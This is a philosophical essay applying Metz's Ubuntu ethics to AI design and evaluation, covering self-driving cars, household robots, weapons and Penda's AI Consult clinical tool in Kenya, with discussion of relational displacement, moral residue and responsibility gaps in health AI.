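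Identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. Workers and managers in a firm may all say "we" and work towards the same targets, though the workers don't do it for the managers' sake. Members of the party that ran apartheid in South Africa also had a strong common identity, and they used it to subordinate everyone else. To illustrate solidarity without identity, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms. Each has a button that brings the other a good meal or some money, and each keeps pressing it out of kindness, without knowing who is helping him. They care about each other but don't think of themselves as a "we". An aid programme would be similar if it used AI to pick out poor households and sent them money without ever speaking to them. Metz thinks solidarity alone is worth more than identity alone, and that the two together are best. He says the combination is what English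 speakers ordinarily call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

The word "honours" rules out doing wrong for the sake of more friendship overall. If people only had to produce as much communal relationship as possible, a doctor could rightly kill one healthy patient and give her organs to three others, who would have more friendships between them than she would have had. Metz therefore says that people should be as friendly as they can, and encourage friendliness in others, without using very unfriendly means.

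The principle refers to a capacity so that it protects people who aren't relating well to anyone. A man too drunk to care about others still has the capacity, and so does a hermit. This clearly differs from Menkiti's view that personhood depends on what someone has achieved.

Woodard finds the emphasis on capacity puzzling. People usually value a capacity because of what it lets them do, so one would expect this capacity to get its value from the relationships it makes possible. He also asks why, if the capacity itself has value, nobody has a reason to use it to maintain a toxic relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Metz could answer that such a relationship lacks solidarity, which involves acting in ways reasonably expected to help. That would exclude many toxic relationships, but perhaps not one in which both people mean well but keep failing. To exclude that one too, Metz would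 probably have to say that the relationship is bad, and Woodard suspects that this would bring back the focus on outcomes that Metz wants to avoid.

Other critics doubt that Metz's theory is still Ubuntu. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions in what sense the theory is African and whether a single value can ground human rights. Oyowe thinks it moves towards the liberal tradition. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, applies Metz's method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek virtue (roughly, self-control), to show how the method goes wrong. He argues that if ubuntu is a virtue, the method can't establish whether it is one virtue among several, the basic one, or virtue as a whole. Metz accepts part of this. He doesn't claim that anyone held his principle before he wrote it down, and in Ukpokolo's collection he claims only that it explains the twelve judgements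 better than its African rivals do, not that it is true. So the argument should be less convincing to readers who reject some of those judgements, and many will reject the duty to have children.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Utilitarians also want people to help each other, but their reasons differ from Metz's. Wright (2021), in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, describes a talk in which Metz compared three objections to poverty. Utilitarians object that poverty harms the poor, and Kantians that it leaves them less free to choose. On Metz's account of Ubuntu, poverty is unjust because the poor have nothing to give to others. This difference could affect how we assess software that distributes welfare. If the software paid people enough to be comfortable but barred them from sharing the money or taking in a relative, a utilitarian might be satisfied, while Metz would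 think part of the injustice remained.

Metz's opposition to utilitarianism is partly an argument among African philosophers, since some African ethics is much closer to utilitarianism than his own. In *Developing African Political Philosophy*, Metz quotes Gyekye as writing that for the Akan the good is "identical with the welfare of the society". Gyekye adds individual rights that limit what anyone may do to promote that welfare. Metz replies that even with these limits a welfare theory can't explain why consensus and tradition matter, since majority votes and unconventional behaviour often raise welfare more efficiently.

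Metz's theory has much the same structure as Kant's, except that people have dignity because they can relate communally, not because they can reason and choose. Lying is wrong under both theories, but Metz's explanation is that liars distance themselves from the people they deceive and put their own aims first. The theories are more likely to differ on someone who keeps his promises and hurts nobody but ignores his neighbours. Metz cites a study of a convent where, after chores and prayers, the German nuns often knitted or sewed while the African nuns sat and talked. The Germans thought the Africans lacked diligence, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people.

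Care ethicists also put relationships at the centre of morality. But Nel Noddings, one of the first, once thought that people have no duty to help strangers, because they don't yet have a caring relationship with them. Metz holds that strangers' capacity to relate communally is enough to give others a duty towards them.

Metz uses communal relationship as a standard for judging groups, whereas collectivists put the group's interests or wishes first. In his view, an unfriendly majority vote or a cruel tradition doesn't become right because the group supports it. Still, his list of judgements includes duties to uphold customs, and some critics think Ubuntu is oppressive in practice.

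### Dignity

In his chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz argues against programming self-driving cars, robots and weapons to maximise welfare. He treats these machines as tools, so if one does wrong, the fault lies with whoever designed or released it. Each of his four arguments starts from a value he finds common in African thought and gives a case in which a machine that maximised welfare would violate it. None relies on his own principle, which makes them easier to accept but also means they support several other theories as well as his.

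The first argument is about dignity. Some African thinkers believe people have dignity because of vital force, an energy from God that runs through everything and is strongest in human beings. Others think it comes from belonging to a community. Metz says either view rules out treating someone merely as a means to the greater good. He imagines a self-driving car with two badly injured passengers who will die unless they reach hospital soon, and the only way to get them there in time is to run down a pedestrian. A car programmed to save the most lives would do it. Metz thinks this would violate the pedestrian's right to life.

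He accepts that a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one should apparently hit the one, so he needs a reason why numbers matter there but not in the hospital case. He doesn't give one, but a plausible reason is that the first car will kill somebody whatever it does, while the car in the hospital case can avoid killing anyone, although its passengers will then die of their injuries.

A utilitarian can reply that programming a car is different from making a single decision at the wheel. The designer is choosing how thousands of cars will behave, which would be harder to keep secret than the lie told by Nozick's sheriff. Pedestrians would soon find out and be afraid to cross the road, so the design would probably do more harm than good. The utilitarian can therefore reach the right verdict, but only because of how pedestrians react. If they got used to the risk, the utilitarian would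 lose this objection to the design, while the man in the road would have the same complaint as before.

### Group rights

The second argument is that peoples, and not only individuals, have rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments agreed in 1981, includes a people's right to resist domination and its rights to natural resources and development. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for foreign economies. If enough foreigners gained, the total benefit could exceed the suffering, and a weapons system that maximised welfare would help to put down a revolt. Metz says a just weapon would fight for the oppressed, however many foreigners gained.

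This is a strong objection to utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that groups have rights of their own. Slavery violates the rights of every person enslaved, so a Kantian would condemn it without appealing to the rights of peoples. Metz acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether group rights are really individual rights, and he says that his argument works either way.

A better test would be a case in which no individual suffers an obvious wrong. Suppose a large country peacefully absorbs a small one against the wishes of most of the small country's people, gives them all a vote and full civil rights, and makes them richer. They now have too few votes to decide anything about their own land or language. Someone who believes in group rights can say that the people, as a group, have lost something they had a right to. A Kantian might object to how the large country took over, but would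 find it harder to explain what is wrong with the arrangement afterwards.

"Whatever the numbers" is also too strong. If helping a revolt would kill ten times as many innocent people as it freed, the argument from dignity would count against the weapon. A weapon can be programmed to support the oppressed only if somebody specifies who they are, and in many wars both sides believe they are resisting domination.

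### Family first

Many African ethicists hold that people should help those close to them before others, or help them more. Metz applies this to a household robot. It should be hospitable to visitors, but if it can save only one person, it should by default save its owner's mother rather than a visitor who isn't close to the family. A robot that maximised welfare might choose the visitor, especially if the visitor were young and healthy and the mother old and ill. Metz also considers a robot that a doctor has programmed to nurse a patient she has looked after for a long time. He thinks it would be wrong for her to let the robot neglect this patient whenever another doctor's patient had slightly greater needs.

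These cases depend on what makes someone close. Traditionally it was blood, but Metz says a more common view now is that people owe more to those with whom they have had a long or strong communal relationship. If a man's aunt brought him up and his birth mother is visiting for the first time, a robot that went by blood would save the mother, but one that went by relationship would save the aunt. The designer would have to let the owner tell the robot who matters to him.

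The argument works best when the robot acts for one person or household. A man may save his own mother first, and it would be strange if he lost that permission by using a machine to do it. But a public hospital acts for everyone who comes to it, and Metz's defence of family first doesn't specify where the preference should stop. He clearly thinks it stops somewhere, since earlier in the chapter, while explaining the appeal of utilitarianism, he calls it "patently unjust" for officials to use government jobs and money to benefit their own families at the expense of the general welfare.

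His theory can explain why. The owner of a home robot is using her own property, whereas a hospital manager looks after beds and staff on behalf of the public. If the manager programs the triage software to move her cousin up the queue, she treats the other patients as outsiders in an institution that belongs to them too. Metz would call that division, the opposite of identity. But this stops family first from justifying favouritism in a public hospital only if duties to the public override duties to relatives there, and Metz's chapter doesn't argue that they do.

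The nursing robot is a harder case, because it presumably belongs to the hospital. If every patient has a regular doctor, a rule that each doctor's robot looks after that doctor's patients first gives everyone the same advantage. If some patients have just moved to the area or could never afford a regular doctor, the rule puts them last, and they may well be the sickest. Metz mentions only "marginally greater needs", so he could agree that a much sicker patient should come first. The hospital would have to decide how much sicker, because the principle doesn't set a threshold.

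### Self-sacrifice

The last argument is that utilitarianism sometimes forbids people to put others first. Suppose a mother and son are both hungry, and the only portion of food would do her slightly more good. A strict utilitarian must say that she should eat it, but most people think she may give it to her son. Metz argues that a mother with a care robot at home should likewise be free to set it to save her sick child first in a fire, even if her own survival would add more to total welfare, but doesn't claim that she must.

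This is probably the least controversial of the four arguments. The mother has this freedom because the life she puts at risk is her own, so she, rather than the manufacturer, should choose the setting. But her death may also seriously harm other people. If she has two more children and no partner, they lose their mother because of a choice she made for their brother. Under an ethic of relationships, this harm ought to matter, and it might give her a reason to choose differently, even if the choice remains hers.

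### What Kantians and rule-utilitarians can accept

Metz concedes that a Kantian could make two of the four arguments, those from dignity and self-sacrifice. Kantians already believe that dignity grounds human rights and that people may give up some of their own happiness for others. Metz tentatively suggests that the other two arguments, from group rights and family first, might separate the theories. Kantians usually explain special duties to particular people by a promise or by benefits received. This covers most families, since most people have accepted a great deal from their mothers, but it fits less well when only one person has helped the other. Suppose a woman has cared for years for a severely disabled brother who could do nothing for her in return, and she never promised him anything. Metz can say that their long relationship is itself a reason for her robot to save him before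 a visitor. A Kantian would have to argue that years of care amount to a promise, which isn't absurd but seems roundabout.

Rule-utilitarians have a better reply to Metz than ordinary utilitarians do. They judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. Metz sets this view aside in a footnote, where he says he thinks many of his objections apply to it but showing this would take extra work. Yet the view suits his subject unusually well, because a program is a set of rules that many machines will follow. A rule-utilitarian designer could forbid a car to run people down on its way to hospital, since everyone is safer if they can trust cars. She could let home robots put their owners' families first, because people generally look after their own relatives best, and let parents put their children before themselves. She could also easily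 defend a rule against conquering small peoples.

In his 2022 book, Metz objects that such theories give the wrong explanation. He says people greet an elder out of respect, not because everyone's needs would be met if greeting were routine. Woodard answers that the person greeting needn't think about welfare at all. They greet the elder to take part in a practice of respect, and welfare becomes relevant only when someone asks whether the practice is worth keeping. Metz also says that nobody in African philosophy has proposed a theory of this kind, but Woodard points out that Gyekye often judges patterns of behaviour, as well as single acts, by their effects on human well-being.

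This reply removes much of the disagreement about how to program a car or a home robot, but the two sides would still defend their rules differently. A rule-utilitarian has to predict how each rule will affect people's welfare, and should change the rule if the predictions turn out wrong, whereas Metz wouldn't let a better forecast decide whether a car may run someone down. They could also disagree about exploiting a small group to benefit a great many people. A rule-utilitarian might have to allow this if the rules could single out that group and everyone else could be sure of never joining it, but Metz would not allow it.

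## Judging a clinical decision tool by its effect on relationships

Metz writes about imaginary cars and robots, but other writers have proposed using Ubuntu to judge AI that clinics already use. In a 2023 paper for FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Amugongo, Bidwell and Corrigan proposed grounding the design, deployment and use of health AI in Ubuntu. IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, made the same proposal in a research brief. It objected that Western principles such as Kantianism have largely shaped the ethics of health AI.

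Penda designed the current version of AI Consult, the tool in its Kenyan clinics, with its clinicians. Korom and colleagues report that in early tests the tool checked the notes only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps and were uncomfortable revising them. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes each part of the notes, so that clinicians would use the advice. The change probably also protected patients' confidence in their clinicians. An evaluator who follows Ubuntu would want patients and relatives to help with the design too. Missing vital signs already trigger a red alert, and relatives might ask for another when the notes don't record who will look after the patient at home.

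At deployment, the evaluator would look at whom the tool reaches and how managers get staff to use it. Once it is in use, the evaluator would examine what happens in the consulting room, for example whether clinicians explain to the family why a plan has changed.

Some Ubuntu accounts start from justice. *Reframing Justice in Healthcare AI* proposes Ubuntu as a guide for AI in African countries where good care is hard to get, and covers ecological and socioeconomic concerns as well as legal ones. On this view, an evaluator should also ask what AI Consult does for people who can't reach or afford a clinic. Utilitarians care about access too, so Mussie's proposal to evaluate the relationships themselves is more distinctive.

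### Relational displacement

Mussie's main worry is what he calls relational displacement, in which clinicians officially stay in charge but authority, responsibility and the standards of good judgement move away from the local relationships in which care takes place. Suppose a clinical officer wants to keep a feverish child overnight because the mother has no help at home, and the software recommends discharge. The officer is free to disagree, but if her manager will ask her to justify her decision only if she disagrees, she will probably send the child home. Mussie thinks that over time this leads to "ethical deskilling", in which clinicians keep their medical competence but have less and less room for their own moral judgement.

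In his research in Ethiopia, staff who treated drug-resistant tuberculosis described "family-like" relationships with patients and adapted treatment protocols to fit patients' circumstances. Software that flagged every departure from the protocol would discourage such adaptations. Some of them may be unwise, and a good tool would catch those.

One objection is that paper protocols displace judgement too. Before using any AI, Penda put decision trees for common conditions into its medical records, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Mussie accepts that the problem is older than AI but argues that AI makes it worse, because clinicians often can't see how a model reached its advice, the training data may represent African patients badly, and one model can spread the same assumptions through many clinics while looking objective.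 This is plausible, but the fair comparison is with the protocols and habits that a tool replaces, and an overworked clinician following a wall chart may not have been exercising much independent judgement either.

Mussie's relational impact assessment, which is meant to detect such effects, has seven domains.

| Domain | Question | What an assessor might look at |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the system make patients and clinicians trust each other more or less? | Whether patients understand AI's part in their care and feel heard |
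| Epistemic agency | Can clinicians interpret, question and overrule the advice? | How often they overrule it, and what their managers expect |
| Relational autonomy | Does it support decisions that respect both the patient's wishes and her relationships? | Patients' and families' part in decisions, and protection from coercion |
| Local knowledge | Do local expertise and context count as real knowledge? | Local testing, clinicians' input and patients' own accounts |
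| Responsibility | Do the people with authority also answer for the results? | Clear roles, and records of who decided what |
| Equity and inclusion | Does the system burden or exclude some groups more than others? | Access, training data and accuracy for different groups |
| Moral residue | Does an acceptable result still leave obligations unmet? | Clinicians' distress and neglected social circumstances |

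Mussie calls this an "illustrative sketch" and reports no test of it on a real system. He wants assessors to repeat it as a tool becomes part of daily practice, and not to reduce it to a checklist or score. He leaves open whether it should be a separate assessment or an addition to existing ones.

Without a score or a threshold, two assessors could disagree about the same clinic and have no way to settle it. Even clinical errors are hard to agree on. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians had training, written definitions and worked examples, yet they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Assessors of trust or moral residue would need at least as much preparation.

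### The widow's referral

Moral residue is what people still owe after a justified decision in which important values conflicted. A doctor with one bed and two patients may be right to admit the sicker one but still owe the other an explanation and further help.

Mussie gives the example of a rural clinic that uses software to decide which patients go first to a distant hospital. The software gives an elderly widow low priority because her risk score is moderate. Her clinician knows that her only caregiver is available for a short time, that the journey will require money and family negotiation, and that she may never get there if she waits. Mussie thinks postponing her care leaves moral residue because the system did not account for the circumstances that make timely care possible.

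His case has no numbers and no second patient, so both are invented here. Suppose the hospital has one place this month and one next month. Prompt treatment would prevent a serious complication in 10 of every 100 patients like the widow, and in 12 of every 100 like the second patient, whose score is slightly higher. Waiting a month lowers each figure by one. The second patient has a 90% chance of completing the journey in either month. The widow's chance is 90% this month, while her caregiver is there, and 20% next month. The figures in the table are the chance of arriving multiplied by the benefit of treatment.

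| Complications prevented per 100 such pairs | Second patient | Widow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second patient goes first | 10.8 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Widow goes first | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.9 |

A utilitarian would therefore send the widow first, without appealing to Ubuntu. The software failed by utilitarian standards because it ranked patients by risk and ignored whether they could travel. Postponing her was a mistake to be remedied with better data. It doesn't count as moral residue in the usual sense, because the decision wasn't justified.

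That data may be hard to get. According to Obong'o and colleagues, the first version of AI Consult sent the model the patient's age and sex, vital signs, clinical notes, test results, diagnosis and medicines, along with any chronic illness or pregnancy. Information about a missing caregiver would reach the model only if a clinician typed it into the notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used that version. In 78% of them, the physicians found no description of a social, cultural or resource constraint that the advice needed to take into account. Some of those patients may have had a constraint that nobody wrote down, though many may have had none.

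Better data can also put people who are alone at a disadvantage. Suppose the widow has no caregiver in any month, so her chance of completing the journey is always 20%. The clinic could pay for an escort, which would raise that chance to 90% and prevent 7 more complications for every 100 such widows. For the same money, it could buy an extra appointment for a man whose sons will drive him, and prevent 8.1 complications for every 100 such men. A utilitarian would buy the appointment every time this choice came up, so having no family would keep these widows from ever getting an escort.

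The two standards give different answers here. On Metz's theory, the widow's isolation doesn't weaken her claim, because she still has the capacity to relate communally. A clinic that always passed over such patients would be treating them as outsiders. The clinic therefore has a reason to pay for some escorts, even though this prevents slightly fewer complications. But a doctor could reach the same conclusion without Ubuntu, from Beauchamp and Childress's principle of justice. Metz's theory also sets no limit on how many extra complications the clinic may accept, although preventing 7 instead of 8.1 seems tolerable and preventing only 1 does not.

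Changing the case once more separates Ubuntu from fairness as well. Suppose the man rightly gets the last appointment. A nurse could spend half an hour with the widow and her neighbours, explaining the decision and working out how she will manage. Or the software could send the widow an honest text message while the nurse checks other patients' blood pressure. The widow's health will be the same either way, and the checks would do slightly more good overall, even counting her disappointment. A utilitarian would send the message. Someone concerned only with fair access might agree, because the widow had a fair chance and got a true explanation. Metz could say that the conversation matters in its own right, because it treats her as part of the "we" that the clinic serves. On that view, the clinic still owes her something even though its decision was justified this time. This is moral residue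 in the strict sense, and a perfectly accurate ranking would not remove it. A sceptic can reply that the patients who miss their checks also lose time with the nurse, and Metz would need to explain why the widow's half hour matters more than theirs.

### Whether Penda's clinicians still decide

AI Consult is a good system for trying Mussie's questions because researchers have studied it in more than one way. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda and for OpenAI (which made the model and funded the study), compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. They found that clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, 32% fewer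 errors in taking patients' histories, and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

The randomised trial then ran from April to July 2025. It was one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

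These studies are most informative about epistemic agency. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they did not have to change anything in response. In the first weeks of the 2025 rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same for clinicians without the tool, whose notes the software checked without alerting them. Penda then appointed "peer champions" to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from a statistically insignificant 4% to 13%.

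This looks rather like relational displacement. Clinicians could still disagree with the model, but managers began to measure disagreement and rank people by it. Their measure does not distinguish a clinician who has a good reason to ignore an alert from one who never read it. One clinician complained that prescribing injections triggered red alerts even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything.

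But clinicians who left an alert unresolved were often wrong. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green signal. The pressure also came from Penda's own staff, so authority moved partly to the model and partly to a local quality team. Removing the coaching to protect clinicians' independence might also have removed much of the benefit to patients.

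The later trial added no incentives, and clinicians did not simply defer to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Physicians judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Mussie suggests counting how often clinicians overrule a system, but a low rate by itself could mean either that they are too deferential or that the advice is good. It would be more useful to know whether they overrule bad advice.

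The safety review of the first version has some evidence on this. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the tool's harmful recommendations, but on only 22% of its helpful ones. That sounds like dangerous deference, but it may partly be the reverse. When the researchers rechecked the recommendations they had classed as major safety concerns, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then went ahead was following her own judgement as much as the model's. (Follow-up found no harm to patients from the tool's bad advice.)

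The tool does fairly well on local knowledge. Physicians judged that 99% of the first version's responses fitted local clinical guidelines. Its mistakes included reading "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Clinicians could catch these errors because they knew the shorthand and the city. Patients and relatives have local knowledge too, but it reaches the model only if the clinician asks for it and writes it down.

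The tool may also have changed relationships among staff, which none of the seven questions covers. Thirteen of the staff Obong’o and colleagues interviewed said it had reduced the time they spent getting second opinions from coworkers, and one recalled that people used to go from room to room to ask. A utilitarian would count the time saved as a benefit. For Metz, helping a colleague with a difficult case is part of working as a "we", so staff also lose something when they spend less time on it. The coaching may have made up for this loss, but the interviews don't show whether staff came to feel more or less like a team.

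### Trust, families and the people left out

The trial came closest to measuring trust. Interviewers asked patients about the clinician's communication, thoroughness and explanations, and the 826 who completed the survey were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had the tool. Patients didn't know which clinicians had it, so this shows that the tool didn't noticeably spoil the consultation, but not how patients would feel about a clinician they knew was taking advice from a computer.

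Patients may also be satisfied with bad treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. The researchers added this analysis later, but if it is right, a clinic could keep patients happy by handing out needless antibiotics. That wouldn't count as a success under ubuntu, at least in Metz's version, because solidarity means acting for people's actual good.

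Neither study measured families' part in decisions, but there is one hint that the tool could help families. Physicians found that clinicians with the tool were less likely to leave out important patient education and follow-up plans. Clearer instructions should help a father who has to give medicine at home, but the notes don't show whether he understood them or whether anyone asked if he could follow them.

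Whether a clinical tool helps a patient can depend on the family, as in a case that Vyonne Njeri, a Nairobi clinical officer, described to Michigan Public. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication. He may need surgery. The alert helped only because Njeri acted on it and somebody took the baby to the specialist. If the family had been unable to go, someone reviewing Njeri's notes would still have judged her decision excellent.

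The trial also had few patients like Mussie's widow. Only 1.5% were over 55. The researchers excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, people too mentally impaired to consent, and people who could not or would not take follow-up calls. These exclusions are normal, but they remove many of the patients whose relatives have the most to decide. All the clinics belonged to one private urban network, so the trial can't show what the tool would do for poorer or rural patients. The trial did not test whether AI could help more people get care. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved, told Michigan Public that this possibility excited him most.

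A tool could reduce access if it made visits longer. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so three extra minutes per visit would matter to the people waiting. In the trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have come from the early rollout.

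On responsibility, clinicians remained accountable for every decision, though who ought to answer when the tool itself is wrong is a separate problem.

The clearest example of moral residue comes from Penda's 2025 comparison of clinicians with and without the tool. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died under the care of a clinician who did not have it. The software, running in the background, had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. In the other group, an infant died although the tool had recommended oxygen, and the clinician may never have seen those alerts either. Penda had a reasonable case for giving the tool to only half its clinicians, since it didn't yet know whether the alerts would help, but one can accept that design and still think Penda owed the young adult's family an account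 of what the software had flagged. An evaluator who only counted errors in each group would miss that obligation.

### What a better study would measure

Researchers could answer many of these questions by adding interviews to the next trial. After each visit, they could ask the patient and whoever will provide care to explain the treatment plan in their own words and to say whether they were as involved in the decision as they wanted to be. They should interview patients alone, so that a woman whose relatives had pressured her could say so.

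This would take far fewer than 139,000 patients, because understanding a plan is much more common than treatment failure. If 60% of guardians (an invented figure) could explain their child's treatment when the clinician didn't have the tool, researchers would need about 1,500 guardians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. They would need somewhat more to allow for similarities among patients of the same clinician. The Kenyan trial had more than 1,750 patients under 18 in each group, so it was probably large enough to detect a change of that size if researchers had asked guardians to explain the treatment.

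Testing trust would require telling some patients when the tool had changed their plan. Researchers could choose these patients at random, then compare how many in each group followed the plan and came back to the clinic. To find out whether clinicians were still using their own judgement, independent physicians could review cases where clinicians disagreed with the tool, using notes on each patient's circumstances as well as the medical record. Clinicians could also report which decisions still troubled them. Researchers would have to repeat all this after a year or more, because displacement and deskilling would probably happen slowly.

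Evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same results. Suppose guardians understood the plan just as well but had less say in it, while treatment failure stayed the same and the clinic kept saving money on antibiotics. A utilitarian would probably keep AI Consult as it is, unless the guardians minded a great deal. Someone judging by Ubuntu would first want Penda to change how clinicians use it, perhaps by having them discuss any change of plan with the family before acting on it.

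## Who answers when a clinical system is wrong

Penda's clinicians remained accountable for every decision they made with AI Consult, although none of them could see how the model reached its advice. This seems fair when a clinician ignores a sensible alert, but less fair when the software is wrong and she has no way of telling. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but nobody has both the control and the knowledge that blame normally requires. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn for themselves.

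*Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. Her AI system classifies it as benign, and because the system has a better record than doctors, she doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist could have recommended the biopsy anyway, but she had good reason to trust the system's classification over her own judgement. The system's developers may have had no way to foresee this error.

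Some philosophers doubt that gaps in responsibility matter or even exist. Ferlito and colleagues report Peter Königs's argument that if someone's negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm, that person is clearly to blame, whether they built the system or operated it. Christian List suggests that some AI systems could be responsible agents themselves, as companies are, though this would do little for a harmed patient's family unless the system also had money to compensate them.

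Königs is right about many real cases. An engineer who hides a failed test is to blame even if no one understands how the model works. But sometimes everyone behaves reasonably and a patient still dies, and then people may owe something even if nobody deserves blame. Unlike blame, a duty to act now doesn't depend on having caused the harm. For example, a driver who comes across a crash should call an ambulance even though she didn't cause it.

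### The Ubuntu-inspired answer

Ferlito and colleagues start from the purpose of holding people responsible, which is partly to draw attention to harm and to show what a community disapproves of. Societies sometimes hold people responsible for things they couldn't control, as when parents answer for damage their children cause, or heads of organisations for mistakes they could not have prevented. But Ferlito and colleagues sympathise with the view that blame is fair only if a person could have acted otherwise, so they don't conclude that the radiologist is to blame. They focus instead on future duties. Doctors should account for their mistakes, but they should also explain diagnoses and prevent errors, which they can do even when nobody knows whose mistake it was.

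The next step uses the Ubuntu idea that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, each of us owes care to the community we are active in, and should take up responsibility without waiting for somebody to assign it. Everyone involved with the AI therefore shares a duty to ask why the harm happened, how to look after the victim now, and how to prevent a repeat. Ferlito and colleagues count developers, companies, governments, regulators, health workers, patients and civilians among those involved.

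They then set out three ideals to guide this work: community involvement, openness, and harmony and partnership. In the radiologist's hospital, patients and relatives, including people harmed by AI errors, would help decide how doctors use the software. Doctors would admit to patients how little they understand about how it works, so that patients could make an informed choice to accept or refuse it. After the death, the hospital would focus on supporting the family rather than punishing a radiologist who meant well.

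This closes one kind of gap, in which nobody has a duty to care for the family or fix the system. It doesn't settle who deserves blame, which Ferlito and colleagues consider a less fruitful question. Openness obliges the hospital to keep people who can evaluate the results, but it won't make an opaque model transparent. Ferlito and colleagues worry about European patients who can't recover their medical costs after an AI error, but they don't say who should pay, so the legal gap remains. They admit their approach is no "silver-bullet" and describe it as inspired by Ubuntu, not as a theory of it.

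Other theories support similar duties. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in social processes that produce injustice share a responsibility to change them. Ferlito and colleagues acknowledge this similarity and the overlap with care ethics. In Ubuntu, the duty instead arises because people's lives and well-being depend on one another, whether or not they helped cause the harm.

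### Why explanations don't restore trust

Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, examine how opaque software affects the relationship between patient and clinician. Software is a black box if neither of them can understand how it gets from the patient's data to its advice. Khan and Ewuoso, who work at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, think this creates three gaps. The clinician can't share information she doesn't have, she can't fairly take the blame for reasoning she neither controls nor understands, and the patient can't make an informed decision. They imagine software that recommends a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it, and a clinician who can't tell the patient whether the software took her faith into account.

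These gaps damage trust because trusting someone involves becoming vulnerable to them. In discussing Ewuoso's work, *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes trust as a moral relationship that carries duties such as honesty and respect. A patient reveals private things and takes medicines she can't assess because she expects the clinician to use his knowledge for her good. If he only passes on a result he can't assess either, she is relying on knowledge he doesn't have.

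Khan and Ewuoso probably overstate the problem. A clinician who can't explain a model still decides whether to follow it, and he may know how often it is wrong about patients like his. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, and few patients take this as a betrayal. For Ewuoso, trust requires the clinician to act with goodwill and try to meet the patient's expectations, not to succeed every time. A clinician who is honest about what he doesn't know can do both.

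Making the software explainable would help, but Khan and Ewuoso give good reasons to think it wouldn't be enough. A model that everyone can understand may still have learned from biased care. It might predict worse outcomes for poor patients, for example, leading a hospital to withhold scarce treatment from them. The vendor may also keep the explanation secret. And an explanation gives patients no say in what the software should consider. Ferlito and colleagues add that most methods for explaining a black box only produce hypotheses about why it gave an answer, and these may be wrong. Amugongo and colleagues therefore want not only explanations but also audits, ways to establish liability and a record of whom developers consulted.

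Khan and Ewuoso's remedies include advisory boards open to people of any education and letting patients decide whether AI is used in their care. They think a patient who agrees to it accepts some responsibility for a bad result. This seems harsh on someone whose only available clinic uses the software, and it can't apply to people too ill to choose. Khan and Ewuoso also oppose opaque AI in patient care but would allow it for triage, which they treat as administration even though the order in which a hospital sees patients can determine who survives.

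### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose a district hospital in South Africa uses an imported triage model. In the hospitals where the vendor trained it, doctors ordered blood tests for patients who worried them, so the model learned that patients without test results are usually fine. The district hospital sends its samples to a laboratory in another town, so no patient has results on arrival. A woman comes in with a fever and fast breathing, possible signs of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The model marks her as routine, the nurse puts her in the ordinary queue, and she dies that night.

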